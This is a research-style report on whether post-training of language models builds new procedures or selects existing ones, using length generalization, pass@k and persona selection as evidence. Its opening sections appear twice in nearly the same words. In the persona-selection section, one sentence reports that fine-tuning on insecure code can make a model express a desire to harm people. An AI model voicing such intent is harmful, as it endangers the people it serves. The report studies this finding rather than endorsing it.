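# Length and horizon generalization in language models: does working past the trained length show that post-training builds new procedures?

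## What it means for a model to work past its trained length

Length generalization is the ability of a trained model to stay correct on problems longer than any in its training data. In the usual example, a language model is fine-tuned to add numbers with up to 10 digits, then tested on adding two 20-digit numbers. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) use these same lengths to explain the idea in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, and they treat the longer test as an indication of whether the model has learned the correct algorithm.

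Column addition works the same way in the eleventh column as in the tenth, so success on sums longer than those in training suggests that a model adds by columns rather than relying on stored patterns of short sums. But a fine-tuned language model first went through a much larger training run on general text, and it may have learned column addition there. If it did, success at 20 digits is evidence about the earlier run and rather weak evidence about the fine-tuning. The dispute behind this topic is whether post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the first run) builds new procedures or only brings out procedures the model already had.

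Models often fail past their trained length. In *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia, a family of open pretrained models, on operands of 1 to 10 digits. They then tested one of the models on 5,000 sums that paired an operand of 11 to 15 digits with one of 1 to 5 digits, and it got none exactly right. The fine-tuned models tended to drop whatever came after the tenth digit and add the rest correctly. For 83186863480 + 3, the output was 8318686351, which is the right answer to 8318686348 + 3.

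### Four quantities that all go by "length"

A 20-digit sum is longer than a 10-digit sum in four ways. It has a greater input length, the number of tokens in the prompt (a token is the unit of text a model reads and writes; for numbers it covers one to three digits). It has greater depth, the number of dependent steps the problem needs, since each column may need a carry from the one before. The response length, the number of tokens the model writes up to and including its answer, is also greater. Finally, the sum takes a person more time, which is roughly the kind of length that task horizon measures. Task horizon is how long a task an agent can complete at a stated success rate, counted in steps or in the time a skilled human would take. Addition is a poor example for distinguishing these four measures because they all increase together.

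Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) separate the effects of input length and depth in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*. They gave models small programs of facts and if-then rules and asked whether a statement followed. In their first design, deeper questions came with longer programs, at a correlation of 0.97, and a regression attributed nearly all of the lost accuracy to context length. They then fixed the program at about 2,600 tokens and varied only the depth of the question. The average accuracy of four open models fell from 85.5% at depth 0 to 68.3% at depth 10, where guessing gives 50%. Length also reduced accuracy, since the same models scored 99.1% on depth-0 questions when the program was only 133 tokens long. The first regression had therefore understated the effect of depth, and any study in which length and depth increase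 together could make the same error.

Response length is an even worse measure of depth. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an early reasoning model asked to add 2 and 3 wrote 901 tokens containing 13 solutions, the first of which was already correct after 39 tokens. Longer responses aren't reliably more accurate either. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 14 basic arithmetic tasks. Microsoft's Phi-4 averaged 379 tokens and 78.9% accuracy, while the related Phi-4-reasoning-plus averaged 6,781 tokens and 69.5%.

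A model's response to the same problem can get shorter when the input gets longer. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, placed a long passage of Shakespeare before olympiad mathematics questions. Qwen3.5-27B's average reasoning length fell from 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%.

Task horizon needs the most care, because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures it by how long a human expert takes, while the name suggests how long an AI system can run on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task duration, in human expert time, at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent succeeds half the time. The agent usually finishes several times faster. METR (2026), a note on the measure's limits, describes it as the amount of serial human labor an AI can replace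 at that success rate. Because the labor must be serial, a thousand one-hour problems in a row count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A search through 10 million words is not a long task either, despite its enormous input, since many workers could split it. Conversely, *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), which counts a task's horizon in sequential decisions instead of human hours, points out that software which summarises old material as it goes can carry a task of many steps through a short context.

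### The training stages and their vocabulary

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same prediction task on chosen pairs of prompt and answer. For addition, the prompt could be "12 + 23 =", and the model would learn only from predicting the tokens of "35".

Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward works differently, because the model writes its own answers. A program checks the final answer and returns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, and training then makes the token sequences that earned a 1 more probable. Nothing in the signal depends on the steps in between. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, samples several answers to one prompt and scores each against the group. In the form that Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*,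 give, the score of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a 20-digit sum and two are right. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, they all earn the same reward, so the prompt contributes no signal from correctness. An outcome reward can therefore only reinforce solutions the model already finds occasionally, though success on easier prompts may change the model enough that it starts to solve harder ones.

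A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. Each written step becomes input for the next, so a model with a fixed number of layers can still carry out a long calculation. Position encoding is how a transformer, the standard architecture, represents each token's place in the sequence. Positions that never came up in training are one possible cause of failure at new lengths.

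### Longer than what, and in which stage

A claim that a model works beyond its trained length needs to specify which stage of training it means. If the fine-tuning data stops at 10 digits, a 20-digit sum is beyond the fine-tuning length, but the pretraining text may well have contained 20-digit sums or other tasks that require lining up long numbers. For most models, nobody outside the developer can check.

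Training on those other tasks can greatly affect how well a model handles a given task past its trained length. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), transformers trained only on addition with the digits reversed struggled past the trained length. When the training mix also included related tasks at greater lengths, the models could add longer numbers, often up to about the length of the related tasks. The effect varied noticeably between random seeds. Still, it means that a model may have already trained on other tasks at a length that is new for the task being tested.

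Researchers who control the pretraining data can tell exactly which training stage's length a problem exceeds. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses problems whose depth is a known number of operations, 2 to 10 in pretraining. If reinforcement learning then uses problems of 11 to 14 operations, a 12-operation problem is deeper than those in pretraining but within the reinforcement learning range, and a problem needs at least 15 operations to exceed both. In the paper's results, reinforcement learning improved the model's best-of-many success only on problems deeper than the pretraining range.

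Seeing a length in training doesn't guarantee that a model handles it well. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested frontier models on additions of 1 to 100 digits, with instructions to write only the answer. Most already made a nontrivial share of errors at 20 digits, though they had presumably seen plenty of long numbers in training. So a claim about extrapolation requires knowing both which lengths the starting model had trained on and how well it did at the test length before the new training began.

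Here "base model" means the model before the post-training stage under study, which may have had other training since pretraining. For example, *Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on additions of up to 12 digits. That model had already been instruction-tuned, but it is the base model for the addition experiment. Before fine-tuning, it scored 2% or less at every length from 17 digits up when it answered directly.

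### What a model could do before: pass@k

A score on single answers can miss a procedure that a model uses rarely. The usual remedy is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer to a problem is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model's chance of solving a problem on each try is p = 0.01, its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@256 is about 92%. If post-training raises p to 0.60, pass@1 rises to 60% and pass@256 to practically 100%. Whether the training seems to have produced a new ability therefore depends largely on which comparison a paper reports.

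Yue and colleagues can't observe p directly, so they draw n answers per problem, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. They average over problems only after computing this estimate for each one. The order matters because models with the same average p can have very different pass@k. A model that always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@256 of 10%, while a model with p = 0.1 on every problem has the same pass@1 but a pass@256 of nearly 100%.

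Yue and colleagues found that base models overtake their reinforcement-trained versions on pass@k once k is large. Much of the case for selection rests on this measure, but it counts correct final answers regardless of how they were produced. Guessing by coin flip on a yes-or-no question gives a pass@10 of 99.9%. Long addition is an unusually clean test because a blind guess at a 20-digit sum has only about one chance in 10^20 of being right. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would include a correct solution at an astronomically large k, so "the base model can do it" has to mean that it can do it at a k that is practical to run.

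Failure is also hard to interpret. In a small pilot, Rivadeneira Quintero let the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reason step by step, and it solved none of 20 problems of 20 digits. That result is statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as 14%, and 19 of the 20 responses hit the 1,536-token limit before giving a final answer. I would call that a failure to finish within the limit, which leaves open whether the model had a usable procedure.

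## What it means for a model to work past its trained length

Length generalization is the ability of a trained model to stay correct on problems longer than any in its training data. Addition is the usual example. A language model might be fine-tuned on sums of numbers with up to 10 digits, then tested on sums of two 20-digit numbers. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) uses these lengths to explain the idea and treats the longer test as an indication of whether the model has learned the correct algorithm.

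Success past the trained length suggests that a model has learned a procedure, though not necessarily during fine-tuning. Column addition works the same way in the eleventh column as in the tenth, so a model that adds by columns should be able to add longer numbers, while a model that has stored patterns of short sums should not. But a language model goes through a much larger training run on general text before fine-tuning, and it may have picked up column addition there. If it did, success at 20 digits is evidence about the earlier run and rather weak evidence about the fine-tuning. The dispute behind this topic is whether post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the first run) builds new procedures or only brings out those the model already had.

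Models often fail past their trained length. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*, fine-tuned the open pretrained Pythia models on operands of 1 to 10 digits. They then tested one of the models on 5,000 sums that paired an operand of 11 to 15 digits with one of 1 to 5 digits, and it got none exactly right. The fine-tuned models tended to drop every digit after the tenth and add the rest correctly. For 83186863480 + 3, the output was 8318686351, which is the right answer to 8318686348 + 3.

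### Four quantities that all go by "length"

A 20-digit sum is longer than a 10-digit sum in four ways. Its input length, the number of tokens in the prompt, is greater (a token is the unit of text a model reads and writes; for numbers it covers one to three digits). Its depth, the number of dependent steps the problem needs, is greater because each column may depend on a carry from the one before. Its response length, the number of tokens the model writes up to and including its answer, is also greater. Finally, a person with a pencil needs more time to solve it, which is roughly what task horizon is about. Task horizon is how long a task an agent can complete at a stated success rate, counted in steps or in the time a skilled human would take. Because all four increase together in addition, it is a poor example for learning how they differ.

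*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) separates the effects of input length and question depth. Models were given small programs of facts and if-then rules and asked whether a statement followed. In the first design, program length rose with question depth (correlation 0.97), and a regression attributed nearly all of the lost accuracy to context length. The second design held the program at about 2,600 tokens and varied only the depth of the question. The average accuracy of four open models fell from 85.5% at depth 0 to 68.3% at depth 10, where guessing gives 50%. Length also reduced accuracy, since the same models scored 99.1% on depth-0 questions when the program was only 133 tokens long. The first regression had hidden the effect of depth, which could happen in any study where length and depth increase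 together.

Response length is an even worse measure of depth. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an early reasoning model asked to add 2 and 3 wrote 901 tokens containing 13 separate solutions, the first of which was already correct after 39 tokens. Extra tokens don't reliably improve accuracy either. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 14 basic arithmetic tasks. Microsoft's Phi-4 averaged 379 tokens and 78.9% accuracy, while the related Phi-4-reasoning-plus averaged 6,781 tokens and 69.5%.

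A model can produce a shorter response to the same problem when its input is longer. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed a long passage of Shakespeare before olympiad mathematics questions. Qwen3.5-27B's average reasoning length fell from 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%.

Task horizon needs the most care because its name suggests how long an AI system can run on its own. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, defines the 50% time horizon as the task duration, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent succeeds half the time. The agent usually finishes several times faster than the human. A note on the measure's limits, METR (2026), describes it as the amount of serial human labor an AI can replace at that success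 rate. Because the labor must be serial, a thousand one-hour problems in a row count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A search through 10 million words is not a long task either, despite its enormous input, because many workers could split it. Conversely, *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), which counts a task's horizon in sequential decisions instead of human hours, points out that software can carry a task of many steps through a short context by summarising old material as it goes.

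### The training stages and their vocabulary

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of prediction on chosen pairs of prompts and answers. For example, if the prompt is "12 + 23 =", the training signal comes only from the tokens of "35".

Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward works differently, because the model writes its own answers. A program checks the final answer and returns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, and training then makes the token sequences that earned a 1 more probable. Nothing in the signal depends on the steps in between. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, samples several answers to one prompt and scores each against the group. In the form that Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give,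 the score of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a 20-digit sum and two are right. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each answer's score is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the prompt contributes no training signal. An outcome reward can therefore only reinforce solutions the model already sometimes reaches, though success on easier prompts may change the model enough that it starts to solve harder ones.

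A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. Each written step becomes input for the next, so a model with a fixed number of layers can carry out a long calculation. Position encoding is how a transformer, the standard architecture, represents each token's position in the sequence. Positions absent from training are one possible cause of failure at new lengths.

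### Longer than what, and in which stage

The phrase "beyond the trained length" is incomplete unless the writer specifies which stage of training it refers to. If the fine-tuning data stops at 10 digits, a 20-digit sum is beyond the fine-tuning length, but the pretraining text may well have contained 20-digit sums or other tasks that require lining up long numbers. For most models, nobody outside the developer can check whether it did.

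Those other tasks can greatly affect how far a model generalizes in length. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), transformers trained only on addition with reversed digits struggled past the trained length. When training also included related tasks at greater lengths, the models could handle longer additions, often up to about the length of the related task. The effect varied noticeably across random seeds. Still, it means that when a model works past the trained length on one task, it may have already trained at that length on another.

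When researchers control the pretraining data, they can tell exactly which training stage's range a problem exceeds. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) measures a problem's depth by its number of operations, which ranges from 2 to 10 in pretraining. If reinforcement learning then uses problems of 11 to 14 operations, a 12-operation problem is beyond the pretraining range but within the reinforcement learning range, and only problems of 15 or more operations are beyond both. In the paper's experiments, reinforcement learning raised the chance of at least one success in 128 tries only on problems deeper than the pretraining range.

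A model may have seen long inputs in training and still handle them poorly. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested frontier models on additions of 1 to 100 digits, with instructions to write only the answer, and most of them already made a nontrivial share of errors at 20 digits. Those models had presumably seen plenty of long numbers. So a claim about extrapolation requires knowing both the lengths the model had trained on and how well it did at the test length before the new training began.

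Here "base model" means the model as it stands before the post-training stage under study, which may differ from the model that pretraining produced. For example, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on additions of up to 12 digits. That model had already gone through instruction tuning, but it is the base model for the addition experiment. Before this fine-tuning, it scored 2% or less at every length from 17 digits up when answering directly.

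### What a model could do before: pass@k

A score on single answers can miss a procedure that a model uses rarely. The usual remedy is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer to a problem is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a p = 0.01 chance of solving a problem on each try, its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@256 is about 92%. If post-training raises p to 0.60, pass@1 rises to 60% and pass@256 to practically 100%. Whether the training seems to have produced a new ability therefore depends heavily on which comparison a paper reports.

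p can't be observed directly, so Yue and colleagues draw n answers per problem, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. They average over problems only after this step, and the order matters because models with the same pass@1 can differ widely in pass@k. A model that always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@256 of 10%, while a model with p = 0.1 on every problem has the same pass@1 but a pass@256 of nearly 100%.

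Yue and colleagues found that base models overtake their reinforcement-trained versions on pass@k when k, the number of sampled answers per problem, is large. But pass@k counts correct final answers regardless of how the model reached them. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question gives a pass@10 of 99.9%. A blind guess at a 20-digit sum has about one chance in 10^20 of being right, which makes long addition an unusually clean test. Yue and colleagues also acknowledge that even random tokens would contain a correct solution if k were astronomically large, so "the base model can do it" has to mean at a k that is practical to sample.

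Failure is also hard to interpret. In a small pilot, Rivadeneira Quintero let the Qwen model reason step by step, and it solved none of 20 problems of 20 digits. That result is compatible with a true success rate as high as 14%, and 19 of the 20 responses hit the 1,536-token limit without giving a final answer. The model may have had no usable procedure, or it may have had one that needed more tokens than the limit allowed.

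### Selection, construction and a test between them

In this report, a procedure is a way of solving a class of problems by applying the same operations to new inputs. An atomic skill is a single operation within a longer solution, such as adding two digits and a carry. Selection is when post-training makes the model more likely to use a procedure that the base model could already carry out. Construction is when post-training produces a procedure that the base model could not carry out as a whole.

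Fine-tuning can construct a new procedure from skills the base model already has. For example, a base model might reliably add single digits and copy long numbers, yet never combine these skills to add 20-digit numbers. If fine-tuning gets it to combine them, that is construction. The same training run can also select procedures that already work. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as able to "exploit, compose, and amplify" skills from earlier training. Composing skills into a new procedure is construction, while amplifying a procedure that already worked is selection.

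Does success at 20 digits favour construction, then? Only so far as that success is likelier under construction than under selection. In symbols, with E for the observed extrapolation, C for construction and S for selection:

P(C | E) / P(S | E) = [P(E | C) / P(E | S)] × [P(C) / P(S)].

The bracket containing E determines how much the evidence changes the odds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that good accuracy at 20 digits has probability 0.6 under construction and 0.5 under selection. The ratio is 1.2, so someone who started at even odds should end up at about 55% for construction, a change that hardly justifies running the experiment.

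Selection would predict the success nearly as well because the selected procedure may be a loop. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues give a simple loop for counting from one number to another, in which the model looks at the latest number written, stops if it is the end point, and otherwise writes the next number. These steps are the same for a count of any length. A small transformer that they trained on counts of up to 50 numbers went on to count sequences of 100 almost perfectly, and because it was trained from scratch, it must have learned its procedure from the short examples. But a pretrained model might already have such a loop and seldom use it. Fine-tuning on short counts could merely teach it to start the loop for this kind of prompt, and the loop would then run for 100 turns as readily as for 50. Both models would produce the same results at 100, even though only the first learned its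 procedure from the short counts.

The ratio can even fall below 1. A procedure that pretraining exercised at many lengths may extrapolate better than one built from short examples, which can pick up a quirk of those examples, as Pythia did when it learned to stop at the tenth digit. In that case, extrapolation is evidence for selection. The ratio rises if there is good evidence that the base model's own procedure breaks down before the test length, since a selected procedure should have the same limits. If the probability of the 20-digit success under selection is then only 0.1, the ratio rises to 6.

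Rivadeneira Quintero's fine-tuned model scored 91.5% at 1 to 12 digits, 13.0% at 13 to 20 and 0% at 21 to 30, so it showed little extrapolation. If it had scored 90% at 30 digits, the contrast with the base model's 2% or less would have been real evidence that post-training built a new procedure. Someone who thinks post-training selects procedures the base model already has could still object that one direct answer per problem is a weak test of what the base model could do.

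## The view that post-training selects procedures the base model already has

A base model can usually answer the same question in several ways. Given a 20-digit sum, it might write the total directly, add column by column, or write a short program. On the selection view, post-training mostly changes how often the model uses each method, without changing the methods.

This has a simple mathematical form. The probability that a base model gives response y to prompt x is

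p(y|x) = Σ_m w_m(x) p_m(y|x).

Here m indexes the ways of answering, w_m(x) is the chance that the model uses way m on prompt x, and p_m(y|x) is the chance of response y when it does. The weights w_m(x) add up to 1 for each prompt. In the strict version of the view, post-training changes only these weights.

A change in how often the model uses each procedure can account for very large gains by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that column addition gets 95% of 20-digit sums right, but the base model uses it only 2% of the time and its other procedures never give the right answer. Its pass@1 is then 1.9% and its pass@256 about 99%. If fine-tuning makes the model use column addition 90% of the time, pass@1 rises to 85.5%, although the model is no better at column addition than before.

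Under the strict version, changing the weights also can't raise this model's accuracy above 95%, because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies of the separate ways. A trained model can't start a solution in one way and finish it in another unless the base model sometimes did so. Given enough tries, the base model should solve whatever its trained version solves, because it already gives some weight to every way the trained model uses.

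That last prediction is meaningful only if the "ways" are few and general, each one a procedure that works on many prompts. Language models give every possible response at least a tiny probability, so if each response counted as its own "way", reweighting could turn any model into any other.

### Base models that catch up

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues tested whether base models catch up. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to publicly released versions trained by GRPO on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The reward depended only on correctness. The six test sets ranged in difficulty from GSM8K to the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad. Base and trained models got the same prompt, with no worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. The team made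 similar comparisons for programming and visual reasoning, where the starting models had already been instruction-tuned.

The base models overtook the trained ones at tens or hundreds of samples per problem. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 samples. The paper's lists of solved problems are more informative than the averages. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not solved.

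Since a model can reach a right answer by luck, Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning. They took the GSM8K problems that a model solved on fewer than 5% of tries and checked every response with a correct final answer. The base model reasoned soundly at least once on 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model on 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 (leaving out one unclear case) and 4 of 6. The samples are small, but it is hard to dismiss the base models' successes as guesses.

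The evidence that the trained model's reasoning was already in the base model is weaker. It relies on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text:

PPL(y|x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})),

where T is the number of tokens. On two AIME problems, the trained model's responses had about the same perplexity under the base model as the most predictable of the base model's own responses. But perplexity averages over all tokens. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one token to which the base model gives a one-in-a-million chance, that token raises the perplexity by only 1.4%. A new and decisive step could easily go unnoticed.

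The claim that base models always outperform their trained versions at large k also goes a little further than the data support. When Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six different algorithms, all six versions scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500 at k = 256 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). Longer training did narrow the range of problems the model could solve. Between steps 150 and 450 of the GRPO run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 on held-out problems from the same source fell from 68.3% to 63.9%.

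Their conclusion covers reinforcement learning only. A model fine-tuned on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than its base model at every k they plotted, and they take this as a sign that it learned new reasoning patterns from its teacher.

### What later studies found

Later work has mostly reproduced the pattern, though researchers disagree more about what it means. In *The Invisible Leash* (2025), six reinforcement-trained models could still solve 93% to 99% of the questions that their base models could, and even the largest models lost more solvable questions than they gained. ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with unusually long reinforcement training, reached 83.3% on AIME 2024 with 8,192 tries per question, compared with 93.3% for its base model.

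*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the falling pass@256 to overtraining. Some problems that the base model couldn't solve in 256 tries became solvable during training, but a growing number of others stopped being solvable. Training only on the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's. These results count against treating a flat or falling pass@256 as proof that the model learned nothing new.

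Averages across models can also hide large differences. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning changed pass@256 by an average of −0.5 points across five models and three benchmarks. Yet Qwen3-8B rose from 12.2% to 36.7% on AIME 2025, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 73.6% to 55.4% on MATH500. If the Qwen gain came only from selection, the base model must already have had working procedures but used them too rarely for them to appear in 256 tries.

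Cai and colleagues also added a little teaching to reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near or just past the limit of what it could solve, then returned to reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above that of the base models, and 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had failed became solvable. The teacher may have supplied whatever was new, so this doesn't refute the selection view of reinforcement learning.

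### Watching the weights move

Qwen's developer hasn't published the model's pretraining data. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on open datasets. Besides general mathematical text, they included up to three sets of worked problems, each with a recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions in two styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary prose. The format of a response showed which dataset it followed, so when the researchers applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K questions, they could roughly track how the weights w_m changed.

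A small model pretrained on all three sets was writing almost only in the TinyGSM format before it had finished its first pass through the training questions, and its accuracy rose most during that switch. TinyGSM also took over in one mixture where 62% of the initial responses followed OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% followed TinyGSM.

Pass@64 declined towards the end of training, as we would expect from the mixture if the formats the model stopped using had solved some problems that TinyGSM didn't. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the base model, the model kept some prose answers, pass@1 ended up about the same, and pass@64 held steady.

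Other results from Zhao and colleagues fit this account less well. When they doubled the OpenMathInstruct1 data in pretraining, reinforcement learning converged on that format and overall accuracy fell, even though TinyGSM answers were more accurate at the start. The 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three sets converged on prose, which began as its rarest format and was less accurate than TinyGSM. If reward only moved weight towards the most accurate format, both models should have converged on TinyGSM's. The formats may improve at different rates during training, but that would mean training changes the p_m as well as the weights.

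More direct evidence that the procedures change comes from a model pretrained on TinyGSM alone. It had no other format to switch to, yet reinforcement learning still improved it. Its programs also became more uniform, for instance in how they copied the question into a comment at the top. A defender of the strict version could divide TinyGSM into tidy and untidy ways of answering and say that training selected the tidy one. But each such division brings the view closer to the empty version, in which every response counts as its own way of answering.

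The same models provide a small example of extrapolation in difficulty. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K, 1-billion-parameter models whose pretraining included OpenMathInstruct2 gained about 10 points on the harder MATH-500 benchmark, while those pretrained without it gained 4 or 5. OpenMathInstruct2 contains synthetic problems modelled on MATH, so training on the easier GSM8K questions seems to have drawn out ability the models already had from pretraining, which fits the selection view.

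Perhaps the most striking support comes from training with random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) randomly rewarded answers from intermediate versions of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model. In one experiment, the training prompts asked the model to solve a maths problem but had random tokens in place of the problem. Accuracy on real test problems started at 20.5% and reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the maths instruction, accuracy never went above 23%. Random rewards can't teach arithmetic, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. The instruction presumably brought out a way of answering that some runs happened to reinforce.

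The best run exaggerates the effect, because selecting it by test accuracy uses the right answers after all. In a related experiment with 16 runs, the best rose from 13.5% to 80%, while the average gain was 4.5 points.

### Selecting a character

Besides a format, post-training could select an answer length or a whole character. Reinforcement learning on parity problems can favour long worked answers that were rare in pretraining. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Their main evidence is about personality. For example, fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a desire to harm people, which makes sense if the training has shifted it towards a malicious character.

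In its formal statement, *the persona selection model* treats each training example as evidence about who is speaking. Characters who would have given the training answer gain weight, and the others lose it. Taken literally, this is Bayes' rule:

P(c | D) ∝ P(c) Π_i p(y_i | x_i, c),

where c is a character and D is the set of training pairs (x_i, y_i). It is the same mixture as before, with characters as the ways of answering.

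Under this rule, short examples could be enough for a model to learn to add long numbers. Suppose a base model imitates a careful writer 1% of the time and a careless one 99% of the time. The careful writer gets 99% of short sums right, and the careless one gets 70%. After 20 correct short sums, the careful writer's weight is about 91%. If the careful writer can also add 20-digit numbers, the model now usually can too, even though all the examples were short.

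Marks and colleagues don't apply their model to length, and they are cautious about the idea that post-training only elicits what is already there. They say this idea is common among developers and very poorly understood, and they think the literal Bayesian version is somewhat too strong. As evidence for the idea, they cite a finding that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data. As evidence against it, they cite small models that seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning.

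The persona selection view leaves room for post-training to add new abilities. For instance, no character in the pretraining text knows Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, so the model has to learn it in post-training. Someone could therefore accept persona selection and still believe that fine-tuning builds new procedures for the Assistant to use.

### How selection would explain extrapolation

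A 20-digit sum looks much like a 5-digit one, with the same plus sign and the same layout. If fine-tuning on short sums makes the model add by columns whenever it meets that layout, the weight on column addition goes up for long sums as well. Assuming the other ways fail, accuracy on n-digit sums is then

A(n) = w(n) a(n),

where w(n) is the weight on column addition after fine-tuning and a(n) is the accuracy of the base model's own column addition. Pretraining determined a(n). The short examples only had to identify which procedure to use.

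This account predicts that the fine-tuned model will break down at the lengths where the base model's procedure does, regardless of the longest example in the fine-tuning data, because A(n) can't exceed a(n). It also predicts similar curves from different sets of short examples that pick out the same procedure, and from a prompt that gets the base model to use that procedure without fine-tuning.

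Some failures seem to count against this view. The fine-tuned Pythia models tended to stop at the tenth digit, where their fine-tuning data also stopped. Nothing about a general procedure from pretraining would make it stop there. Fine-tuning seems to have shaped the procedure itself, or at least tied it to short inputs.

On this view, the most surprising successes would be on problems that the base model never solves. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports such a success with a model that solves mazes shown as images. The base model never solved a maze of five or more steps in up to 512 tries. Reinforcement learning extended its effective range from 2 steps to about 6. If the base model had a working procedure for one of the longer mazes and used it in even 1% of tries, the chance of at least one success in 512 tries would be more than 99%. A defender could reply that the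 base model had the right procedure but kept getting individual steps wrong. In that case, training improved the steps, which the strict version of the view doesn't allow. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* found gains in best-of-128 success only on problems deeper than those in pretraining, which raises a similar difficulty.

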